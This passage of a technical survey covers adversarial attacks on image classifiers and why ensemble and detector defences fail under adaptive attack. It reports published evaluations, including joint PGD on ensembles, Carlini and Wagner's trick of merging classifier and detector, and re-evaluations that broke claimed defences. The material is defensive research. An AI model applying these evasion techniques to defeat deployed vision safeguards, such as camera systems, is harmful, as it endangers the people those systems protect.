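Adding networks makes the attack harder, but only gradually. With five unrelated classifiers, the attacker can follow the gradient sign shared by most of them at each pixel value and shift each score by about 1.8. This attack fails with a budget of 8 brightness steps but succeeds with 10. Real networks share features, so their gradients overlap more than the random signs in this example.

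Wang and colleagues also computed perturbations on four convolutional networks together, averaging their outputs. Each network misclassified between 99.4% and 100% of the altered images, so all four must have failed together on at least 98.8%, even if their correct answers all fell on different images. Against transformers that the attack had not used, the same perturbations succeeded 32% to 68% of the time, about twice as often as the momentum attack from ResNet-50 alone. This agrees with an earlier result reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), that an image optimised to fool five networks is more likely to fool a sixth.

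The correlation between two networks' errors on clean images cannot predict how correlated their errors will be under attack. Errors on clean images overlap because some images are hard for both networks, whereas an attacker can make almost any image hard for both. Suppose two networks each fail on 1% of clean images and 99.5% of attacked ones, and their failures are independent within each group. If half of all images are attacked, the correlation across all images is about 0.97 because the attack causes both networks to fail, even though the correlation on clean images alone is zero.

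If the system requires all the networks to agree, the attacker must get the same wrong label from each. In the 2026 benchmark, a basic joint attack aimed at a chosen label succeeded on 98.9% to 99.7% of images for three of the convolutional networks but only 40.4% for the fourth, VGG-16, so all four agreed on that label for at most 40.4% of images. This attack gave the four networks equal weight, and an attacker who noticed the weak result could give VGG-16 more weight next time.

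## Ensembles under adaptive attack

Ensembles often withstand perturbations computed on one of their members. Early papers reported this as robustness, but most of the gains disappeared when later evaluations used perturbations computed on all the members together.

### The case for ensembles

In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018) proposed an ensemble as a complete defence. They worked for ETAS, part of the Bosch group, and gave self-driving car cameras as an example. Most other defences lowered accuracy on clean inputs, whereas averaging several networks usually raises it.

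Each of their ensembles had ten small convolutional networks and chose the label with the highest average probability. All the networks started from different random weights. In three of the four designs, they also differed in another way:

- Mixed designs gave some networks extra filters or an extra layer.
- Bagging trained each network on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains about 63% of the training images, many of them more than once.
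- Noise training added a little Gaussian noise to the training images.

The attacker knew all the weights and used either FGSM or the basic iterative method, the forerunner of PGD. Each attack followed either one member's gradient or the average of all ten. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the iterative attack had an L∞ budget of 0.02, about five brightness steps.

| Design | Clean, one network | Clean, ensemble | Attack on one network | Attack on ensemble, one gradient | Attack on ensemble, average gradient |
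|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights only | 79.8% | 84.5% | 11.9% | 52.3% | 68.3% |
| Mixed designs | 79.0% | 84.0% | 11.4% | 52.6% | 67.7% |
| Bagging | 78.2% | 84.2% | 12.8% | 56.2% | 71.7% |
| Noise training | 71.6% | 76.9% | 30.8% | 67.4% | 72.8% |

Ensembles were more accurate than single networks in every comparison. Bagging also did far better than a single adversarially trained network, which had 31.1% accuracy under the iterative attack. However, that network was trained only against FGSM, and the comparison used the average-gradient attack, the weaker of the two attacks on the ensemble.

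In the last two columns, the attack using the average gradient is weaker than the attack on one member, the reverse of the expected order. An attacker with ten gradients can ignore nine of them, so a well-built joint attack cannot do worse than an attack on just one. Strauss and colleagues suspected that the members' gradients pointed towards different maxima and interfered with one another. The attack settings made this worse because eight steps of 0.0025 add up to exactly 0.02, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. FGSM, which takes a single step, gave the expected order. With a budget of 0.03, the ensemble whose members differed only in their random initial weights kept 45.4% accuracy when the attack used one gradient and 33.0% when it used the average. Strauss and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only simple attacks.

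### One objective for all the members

To attack every member at once, the attacker needs a single number to maximise. Using the average of the members' losses can focus the attack on networks it has already fooled, with little effect on the others. This is because the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct logit has the same size as the total probability the network gives to wrong labels. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 99.9% has a slope of size 0.001, while a fooled network that gives it only 1% has a slope of size 0.99.

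Summing Carlini-Wagner penalties with κ = 0 avoids this, because a network adds nothing to the sum once it is fooled. Against a majority vote, the attacker can ignore the most resistant members and concentrate on the rest.

Geometry limits how much protection different members can provide. Suppose N networks are equally sensitive to small changes, and the cosine of the angle between any two of their gradients is ρ. A step in their common direction moves each network by

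√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

of the amount that the best step of the same L2 size against that network alone would achieve. For three networks with perpendicular gradients, ρ is 0 and the result is 58%, so the attacker needs a perturbation about 1.7 times as large. With ρ = 0.5, the factor is only about 1.2. Ten perpendicular gradients would raise it to about 3.2. Carlini and Wagner's average L2 change of 0.17 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network would then become about 0.54, slightly more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. This would be a real gain, but networks trained for the same task share many features, and their gradients may also line up farther from the original image.

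Some evaluations do not optimise the attack jointly against all members of the ensemble. Liang and Samavi (2021), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, trained 50 networks, added noise to each input and let the system abstain if the vote was too close. A split of 30 to 20, for example, would not count as a clear majority in their statistical test at the 5% level. They attacked one randomly chosen network, or added together perturbations computed separately for several. Because each perturbation is computed without regard to the others, they can cancel when added. Liang and Samavi also adapted Cohen and colleagues' certificate to the noisy ensemble.

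### Training the members to differ

If networks trained separately share too many weaknesses, a designer can train them together and reward them for differing. Rewarding them for making errors on different images tends to reduce accuracy, as Gottschalk and colleagues found with their strongest penalty. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead lets all the networks agree on the correct label and rewards them for distributing the remaining probability differently among the other labels.

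Suppose three networks classify a picture of a dog, and each gives "dog" a probability of 0.7. The first divides the remaining 0.3 among car, frog and ship, the second among plane, truck and cat, and the third among bird, deer and horse. If an attack on the first network raises the probability of its second most likely label, the other two networks initially give that label a probability of zero.

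To measure this, Pang and colleagues remove the correct label from each network's list of probabilities, scale the rest to length 1, and make the lists the columns of a matrix M. The diversity is

ED = det(MᵀM)

This is the squared volume of the shape that the lists span. For two networks, it equals 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 0 if the networks distribute their remaining probability in the same proportions and 1 if they have no wrong label in common. Training minimises the sum of the networks' usual losses minus a reward:

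α · H(F) + β · log(ED)

H(F) is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, and α and β set the strength of the two terms. The entropy term is necessary because, without it, the best solution puts all the probability on the correct label and leaves none to distribute among the wrong ones. With Pang and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10 (three networks, α = 2 and β = 0.5), their formula for the ideal solution gives the correct label a probability of about 0.59. Each network gives about 0.14 to each of three wrong labels.

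The tests used ensembles of three ResNet-20s, small convolutional networks with 20 layers. Each network became slightly less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, but the ensemble's accuracy rose from 93.2% to 93.4%. Under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps, the ensemble's accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-100, accuracy at the same budget rose less, from 11.7% to 18.3%.

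The reward applies to the networks' predictions on unaltered training images. It does not directly control how those predictions change when an attacker alters the pixels, so networks that rank different classes second can still rely on the same fragile features.

*DVERGE* (2020) addresses those features more directly, using the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) sets out its training loss, which works roughly as follows for two members:

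1. Take two training images, such as a dog and a car.
2. Change the car picture slightly so that one internal layer of the second network responds to it as it does to the dog.
3. Train the first network to label the altered picture "car".
4. Swap the networks' roles and repeat with other images and layers.

Each network learns to ignore patterns that mislead the other. In the simplified version used in practice, the networks train only on images altered to contain these patterns.

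*TRS* (2021) adds a penalty for every pair of networks that encourages them to have different gradients and to change smoothly as the image changes. Smoothness matters because, without it, two gradients can be perpendicular at the original image but point the same way a short distance from it. An iterative attack would find that shared direction in its next steps.

Both methods reduce what pairs of networks share, which should make perturbations transfer less. The loss in *DVERGE* uses perturbations computed on one member at a time, so it does not train the ensemble against a joint attack. Even if training made all the gradients perpendicular, the geometric argument implies that a joint attack could still succeed with a perturbation √N times as large in L2 norm. Philippon and Gagné (2023) wrote in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*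 that most ensemble defences remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

### Three ensembles and stronger attacks

Tramèr and colleagues included three ensembles among the thirteen defences they attacked in 2020, choosing those that appeared strongest. One was by Pang and colleagues. Its training seemed unlikely to mask gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues expected ordinary attacks to succeed if they ran for long enough. The PGD attack in the original evaluation had used ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. A pixel value could therefore move by at most the budget in total, so if it started near one edge of the permitted range, it could not reach the other.

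They started from the released code and weights and improved the attack one change at a time. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, ten steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The different attack repeated a few times | 0% |

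A different attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then follows the decision boundary back towards the original image. Changing only the step size removed almost half of the reported accuracy. The original paper tested many attacks, but three of them (PGD, the basic iterative method and a version with momentum) were so similar that they stopped short for the same reason.

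EMPIR, the second ensemble, combines networks of different numerical precision by majority vote. On CIFAR-10, it used one full-precision network, one with four-bit weights and two-bit activations, and one with two bits for both. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. This objective is not ideal, because it includes all three networks when an attacker needs to fool only two. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% with a budget about three times as large, 0.1, so its attack must have missed many adversarial examples.

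The third defence uses error-correcting codes from communications. Each class gets a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and each network predicts one bit. The system chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted string. If the codewords for "cat" and "dog" differ in eight places, the predicted string for a picture of a cat is still closer to "cat" than to "dog" when three bits are wrong. This works well when bits fail at random, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that changes many bits together.

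The original paper claimed 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031. It also reported nearly 40% with a budget of 0.5, at which no classifier can do better than guessing, so its attack had clearly failed. The attack failed because a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the computed gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed part of that chain for their attack and used a loss based on logits, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then tried all nine wrong labels from five random starts and kept any success found along the way, which brought accuracy below 5%.

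Philippon and Gagné later improved the design of such codes and reported that the resulting ensembles were more robust to adaptive attacks than ordinary ensembles of convolutional networks. They increased this robustness further with a form of adversarial training made for code-based ensembles.

Robust members may be a better starting point than diverse ones. Pang and colleagues reported that their diversity reward raised the accuracy of adversarially trained ensembles from 32.8% to 36.2% under PGD with a budget of 0.02. Tramèr and colleagues attacked only the version without adversarial training, so they did not refute this gain, but Pang and colleagues had measured it with the same ten-step attack. In MixedNUTS, which pairs a robust network with an ordinary one, most of the robust accuracy presumably comes from the robust member.

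### Choosing members with a verifier

A designer can train more networks than needed and keep those that share the fewest weaknesses, instead of training networks to differ. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) uses exact verification for this because attacks can miss shared weaknesses. A verifier can also prove that no perturbation within the budget fools two networks at once.

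Their method selects five of ten networks:

1. Find 200 images that all ten networks classify correctly.
2. For each pair in a provisional ensemble of five, ask the verifier whether one permitted perturbation can make both networks wrong. The share of images where it can is the pair's mutual error score.
3. Give each network a uniqueness score, which is 1 minus its average mutual error score with the other four.
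4. Replace a network that has a low score with an unused one that would score higher, and repeat until no replacement helps.

For example, if a network shares errors with the other four on 20, 30, 20 and 22 of the 200 images, its average mutual error score is 11.5% and its uniqueness score is 88.5%.

Checking networks in pairs keeps the computation manageable. On MNIST, most pair checks took a few seconds and about 1% timed out. When Amir and colleagues checked whole ensembles of five, 35% of the checks were still unfinished after 24 hours. The networks were very small and fully connected, with one hidden layer of 30 units, so the method is far from practical for the convolutional networks in a camera system.

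Replacing one member raised the ensemble's robust accuracy on 200 randomly chosen test images, and choosing a worse member lowered it. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The 200 images used to choose the MNIST members all showed the digit 0, but the improvement extended to other digits.

The verifier also found many shared errors that gradient attacks missed. Amir and colleagues extended FGSM and its iterative version to fool two networks together, then tested them on 108,000 combinations of network pair, image and budget from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The verifier found a shared error in 49,978 cases, and the strongest gradient attack found one in only 27,703 cases. On MNIST alone, the attack found only a third of the errors the verifier found. These attacks were weaker than a modern PGD attack with many restarts, so the gap does not apply to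 every gradient method. But they missed these errors even though the networks were tiny and had no defence to mask their gradients.

Clean accuracy did not reveal these shared weaknesses. The two MNIST ensembles used networks of the same design and had similar clean accuracy, 97.8% for the first and 97.3% for the second. But the verifier found that pairs of networks shared errors in 45% of cases on average in the first ensemble, compared with 23% in the second. The strongest gradient attack found shared errors in only 17% and 7.5% of cases, respectively.

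The verifier counts a mutual error even when the two networks give different wrong answers, such as when one classifies a 9 as a 2 and the other classifies it as a 7. A system that requires agreement would detect this disagreement, so a mutual error does not always defeat it.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that combines several kinds of redundancy inside one network. Their paper, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. With a little adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, both above the best published results at the time.

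The first component is a set of copies at different resolutions, inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye. The program shrinks a 32 × 32 picture to widths of 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges these copies to the original size and also keeps a full-resolution copy. Each copy receives random noise, a shift of up to three pixels and small changes in contrast and colour. The network processes all four as one image with 12 channels instead of three.

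The second component attaches a linear classifier to each chosen intermediate layer of the network, and each classifier scores every class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack changed the network's final output from "dog" to "car", the features in earlier layers still mostly indicated a dog, so combining the layers' predictions could still give the correct class.

The third component, CrossMax, combines the scores. With a plain average, an attacker can concentrate on one layer and raise its score for a wrong class so far that it outweighs all the others. CrossMax limits this in three steps. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from that class's scores in every layer. Finally, it takes the middle value for each class. In the following example, three layers score three classes, and an attacker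 has captured layer C:

| Layer | Original scores | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, 0 |
| B | 3, 1, 0 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, −1 |
| C | 0, 9, 1 | −9, 0, −8 | −9, 0, −6 |

The averages of the original scores are about 1.7, 3.7 and 0.3, so averaging picks class 2. The middle values in the last column are 0, −1 and −1, so CrossMax picks class 1, which has the highest score in two of the three layers. Raising layer C's score for class 2 from 9 to 900 would not change the CrossMax result.

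For intermediate layers, the released code takes the third-highest value instead of the median. Any class that three layers rank first then receives 0, the highest possible score. An attacker can therefore tie a wrong class with the right one by making three layers rank it first, even in a network with dozens of layers.

CrossMax also makes gradients less informative. In the example, layer A supplies the result for class 2. A small rise in layer B's score for class 2 doesn't change that result, so the gradient at that point doesn't show an attacker how to change layer B's score. As the scores change, a different layer may supply the middle value, and the gradient then changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered this switching an advantage, but it can also cause gradient masking.

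Attacks on an ordinary network usually look like noise, but large perturbations optimised against this defence produced recognisable features of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as a further sign of robustness, because adversarially trained networks often have the same property.

### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) tested the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, the first version of the paper later retitled *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained it with the released code because the larger models behind the highest claims were not public. The original attack failed the unit test by Zimmermann and colleagues, finding only 60% of the planted adversarial examples when 95% was needed to pass. A plot of the loss around an image showed sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the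 random choices constant.

To get past the masking, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbations, then tested them on the real defence. If CrossMax had provided genuine robustness, these perturbations should have failed. Most of them worked, and further steps dealt with the rest. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images from each dataset, averaged over ten runs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. From the PGD row to the faulty row, each attack builds on the one before.

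| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with an average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| A few more steps against the real CrossMax | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeated rounds, first version (faulty) | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Best adaptive attacks, corrected version | 10.9% | 13.6% |

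On CIFAR-10, replacing CrossMax lowered accuracy the most, by about 21 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, running PGD for 500 steps lowered accuracy slightly more than replacing CrossMax did. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had independently posted a similar attack in a public comment on the defence, and Schlarmann became a co-author of the corrected version.

The fault in the first version was a programming error. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the code limited the change in each round to 8 brightness steps, but measured it from the previous round's result instead of the original picture. The largest total change was 8 steps after the first round, about 16 after the second, 24 after the third and 31 after the fourth. After the standard 20 rounds, it could reach 160. Those attacks therefore provided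 little evidence about robustness to small perturbations.

Fort found the error in December 2024, when his own version of the attack, which tracked the size of every perturbation, gave different results. Jie Zhang confirmed it by email, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly. Checking the largest difference between each finished image and its original would have caught it.

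The 12.5% in the table comes from the first version and is lower than the corrected final result for CIFAR-100. The same error may have affected that row, although the difference is within the variation between runs.

The correction changed the conclusion from almost no robustness to very little. The 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was measured on only 100 images, so its margin of error is about six percentage points. Even the top of that range is far below the 44.04% that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept under AutoAttack.

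Fort maintains that the defence is meaningfully robust. He attacked a stronger version that combines all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network, and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. The corrected figure of 13.6% comes from a weaker model, so the two results are compatible. But Fort was testing his own defence, and his note gives few details of the attack. The result is also only about half of the 42% accuracy that the CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench kept under an attack adapted to its added step.

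He also questioned whether every successful attack should count against the defence. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of classes. Most people chose the same wrong labels as the model, "road" for a house and "mountain" for a sea. If people also see a different object, the perturbation has arguably changed the picture's content. But two selected images cannot show how often this happens, and the short list made people more likely to agree with the model.

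Zhang and colleagues reject the argument that recognisable perturbations imply robustness. Many robust models have such perturbations, but so does this defence, which remains easy to fool. They still consider combining resolutions useful for visualising what a network has learned and for generating images with CLIP. They also credit it with producing perturbations that transfer to large models that process images and text, such as GPT-4.

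## Detectors and stacked checks

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a check that accepts or rejects each input. Accepted images keep the classifier's label, so the detector affects results on clean images only when it rejects one by mistake. Some designs stack several checks and reject an image if any of them flags it, in the hope that no perturbation can pass them all.

### Learning what normal images look like

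In 2017, Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, in *CuRTAIL*, proposed a stack called modular robust redundancy. They assume that training images cover only a small part of the space a network can represent, and that adversarial examples lie in the rest. Each module learns which part normal images occupy, using clean images only. Building a module for an internal layer takes three steps, and a fourth applies it:

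1. Copy the classifier, choose a layer as the checkpoint, and scale the features there to length 1.
2. Retrain the copy with an extra loss that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its own class and pushes them away from the other centres.
3. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class.
4. In use, take the original classifier's label, such as "cat", and compute how likely the copy's features are for a cat. If the likelihood is below a threshold, raise an alarm.

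The user sets the threshold through a "security parameter", the share of clean training images that would fall outside it. Another module works on the pixels, learning a dictionary of 225 typical small patches for each class. It rebuilds the incoming picture from a few of these patches. If the classifier labels the picture "cat" but the cat dictionary reproduces it badly, the module raises an alarm.

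The full design weights the internal modules by the sensitivity of their layers and merges all the results into one score. The experiments used one internal module and one pixel module, and the system rejected an image if either module raised an alarm. The table gives the share of clean images that the system rejected when its threshold was strict enough to catch a given share of attacks. The ImageNet test used only ten classes.

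| Attack and dataset | 90% of attacks caught | 95% caught | 99% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, MNIST | 2.8% | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 12.0% | 17.9% | 40.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ImageNet | 7.9% | 7.9% | 21.3% |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 8.1% | 21.1% | 62.9% |
| FGSM, ImageNet | 14.2% | 26.8% | 60.7% |

The attacker that Rouhani and colleagues call white-box knew only the classifier and did not try to evade the checks. Even against this attacker, catching 90% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 meant rejecting about one clean image in eight.

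### Checks before and after the classifier

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019) objected in *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* that a system that only raises alarms cannot keep working under attack, as a self-driving car must. Their defence tries to restore the correct label and flags the image only if that fails. Its input layer makes altered copies of the image, and the best set on ImageNet used a median filter and rotations of −9 and 6 degrees. Its output layer gives the image to other networks, which verify or replace the classifier's answer.

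Wei and colleagues chose those networks using the kappa statistic, which measures how often two networks agree beyond what chance would produce. If two networks agree on 80% of images and would agree on 10% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.78. The researchers preferred teams with a low average kappa because the networks in them disagree more.

The defence was tested on 100 ImageNet pictures with ten attacks, including versions of FGSM, the basic iterative method and the Carlini-Wagner attack. An attack counted as stopped if the system restored the correct label or flagged the image.

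| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attacks stopped, average of ten | Attacks stopped, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a network called MobileNet) | 69.5% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Three altered copies | 75.0% | 82.8% | 53% |
| Best team of networks | 80.5% | 94.9% | 91% |
| Same team, given the rotated picture | 82.5% | 94.7% | 89% |
| Same team, with the rotated picture going only to MobileNet | 89.0% | 97.0% | 89% |

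Combining the two layers added nothing in one arrangement and about two percentage points in the other. With only 100 pictures, that two-point difference may be due to chance.

Wei and colleagues tested an attacker who knew of none of the checks. They computed every perturbation on MobileNet alone, and their FGSM attack changed each value by only two brightness steps. The verifying networks, each used alone with no defence, still classified 70% to 93% of the altered pictures correctly. The experiment therefore mostly measures how poorly small perturbations computed on MobileNet transfer to other networks. An attacker who included those networks in the calculation would be carrying out an ordinary joint attack on an ensemble, with a rotation as one more layer.

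### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different levels of knowledge. Six did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of the detector. One of these, by Metzen and colleagues, uses a second network to examine the classifier's internal layers. It caught 99% of simple attacks, but against the Carlini-Wagner attack it caught 81% and rejected 28% of clean images.

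For an attacker who knows everything, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class, "adversarial". The logit of that class is

(D + 1) × (largest logit of the ordinary classes)

where D is the detector's output, which is positive when it raises an alarm. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and frog are 4, 2 and 1. If D is 0.5, the extra logit is 6 and "adversarial" wins. If D is −0.5, the extra logit is 2 and "cat" wins. The attacker can now run the usual attack on the merged network with "dog" as the target. If it succeeds, the classifier labels the image "dog" and the detector accepts it.

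This attack, or a version adapted to the detector, defeated all ten detectors. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple datasets. The table shows the average L2 change needed to reach a chosen wrong label.

| What the detector examines | Dataset | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image, using a second network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
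| Internal layers, using a second network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| How typical the last hidden layer's features are | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| How much the answer varies under random dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The dropout detector, by Feinman and colleagues, switches off random units, classifies the image many times and flags it if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of attacks on the merged network, because its measure of variation made the objective hard to optimise. Carlini and Wagner then held several random versions of the network fixed and summed the attack's penalty over them, which fooled the detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this required an average L2 change of 1.1, about five times as much as without the detector. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector of the ten that was not completely broken. The change was more than twice the L2 budget of 0.5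 common in later tests, so the detector might have kept some accuracy within that budget, at least against this attack.

Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. One worked on MNIST because pixels at the edge of a real digit image are nearly always zero, while ordinary attacks change them slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving those pixels alone, and the detector also failed to separate clean images from altered ones on CIFAR-10. Another detector measured how typical an image's features were of its class, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

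Keeping the detector's weights secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of one defence on separate halves of the MNIST training images and attacked the first copy. The same perturbations fooled the second copy 98% of the time and were only 4% larger than those needed to transfer between undefended networks.

### Adding more checks

*ATHENA* (2020) argues that weak defences can complement each other if there are enough of them and they are diverse. It trains a separate classifier for each of many image transformations and combines their answers, because no set of two or three transformations worked against every type of attack. This is a good reason to use many checks against a fixed list of attacks, but an adaptive attacker can design one perturbation to target all the classifiers at once.

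He and colleagues tried this on two combinations besides feature squeezing. The first joined three CIFAR-10 detectors not designed to be used together: one examines the image, Metzen's examines internal layers, and Feinman's measures how typical the features are. The system rejected an image if any detector raised an alarm. He and colleagues used the merged network again, setting D to the highest of the three detector outputs, so the attack always had to lower the strongest alarm. The average L2 change rose about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, and was still too small to see.

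They also attacked each detector separately to find out why combining them added so little. Images designed to evade the first detector also evaded Feinman's detector 96% of the time and Metzen's 43% of the time. Images designed to evade Feinman's detector evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. The detectors therefore differed, but one small perturbation could still evade all three.

The second combination was an ensemble of specialists for MNIST. For each digit, one specialist learns the digits that attacks most often confuse with it, and another learns the remaining digits. A generalist network learns all ten. Exactly one specialist in each pair learns any given digit, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. The developers expected an attack to make some of these 11 networks disagree. He et al. made all 11 agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit for every image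 they tried.

The average change was 2.50, reported as 81% more than for a single network. That probably overstates the benefit, because the single-network figure, 1.38, appears to come from attacks that could succeed with any wrong label, which are easier than attacks that must produce a chosen one.

In *Safe Machine Learning and Defeating Adversarial Attacks*, Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues also tested their modular robust redundancy defence against an informed attacker. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST against different numbers of internal modules, leaving out the pixel module because it has no usable gradient.

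| Modules | Attacks stopped (1% setting) | Clean images rejected | Attacks stopped (5% setting) | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 2.9% | 46% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 64% | 6.1% | 69% | 16.2% |
| 16 | 66% | 8.4% | 84% | 27.6% |

At the 1% setting, a single module missed 57% of attacks. If 16 modules failed independently, about 0.01% of attacks would get past all of them, but 34% did. Going from 4 modules to 16 raised the detection rate by only two percentage points, although each module takes as much computation as the classifier. The stricter setting stopped more attacks but rejected more than a quarter of clean digits. These figures, from the easiest of the common datasets, are hard to reconcile with Rouhani and colleagues' claim that their method withstands white-box attacks.

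False alarms also accumulate when any one check can reject an image. Carlini and Wagner examined a chain of simple classifiers attached to successive layers, which accepts an image only if every classifier accepts it. When trained to recognise Carlini-Wagner attacks, the chain rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Rejecting an image only when every check flags it would reduce false alarms, but an attacker would then need to evade only one check.

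Smaller claims have held up better under adaptive testing. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, run a network twice. The first run guesses the label, and the second keeps only the internal units most important for that label. On adversarially trained networks, this gave an average gain of about 1.5% under attacks designed for the defence and took about twice the computing time. The result gives an idea of how much a check added after training can contribute, although the method is not a detector because it never rejects an image.

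### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Rejecting an altered picture seems easier than labelling it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that in principle the difference is limited. Suppose a system with a detector is robust up to a distance ε for some image. This means that it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The following procedure turns it into a classifier that always gives a label and is robust up to ε/2:

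1. Give the received image to the system. If the system returns a label, use it.
2. If the system rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the system accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

If the attacker moved the original by at most ε/2, the search must succeed, because the original lies within range and the system accepts it. Any image found in the search is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the system never accepts a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

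Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a detector for ε by rejecting every image that lies within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. The proof uses a point halfway between the original and the altered image, which exists for L2 and L∞ but not for every measure of distance. The detector also rejects clean images near a decision boundary, so the proof guarantees a clean accuracy only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

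Neither construction is practical, because the search is intractable for a deep network. Tramèr uses the first one to check whether published claims are plausible. A CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. The claims for 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

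The argument assumes that unlimited computation would not make robust classification much easier. If it would, a strong detector need not be suspicious. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness that way, and that the limit seems to be training data. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did. His definition also counts a rejected clean image as an error. It gives the attacker unlimited knowledge, so the theorem does not rule out detectors that work against weaker attackers.

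The factor of two also leaves some room for detectors to improve on classifiers. By the reverse construction, the classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 would yield a detector with 79% at 8/255, while classifiers of that period reached about 66% at 8/255. However, the detector's clean accuracy might also be only 79%, and the construction requires a search that nobody can carry out exactly.

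### False alarms at 30 frames a second

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it rejects 1% of clean images. Even that rate is high for a camera, because a system processing 30 frames a second handles 108,000 frames an hour and would raise 1,080 false alarms. Modular robust redundancy needed a 12% false-alarm rate to catch 90% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10. At that rate, the same system would raise 12,960 false alarms an hour.

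Attacks are presumably rare, which makes each alarm less informative. If an attacker alters one frame an hour and the detector catches 90% of altered frames, fewer than one alarm in a thousand comes from an attack. An operator or an automatic fallback would soon have to ignore the alarms.

To limit false alarms to one every ten hours, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million frames. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million independent clean frames without a false alarm. With a test set of 10,000 images, the lowest rate that can be confirmed is about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 32 false alarms an hour.

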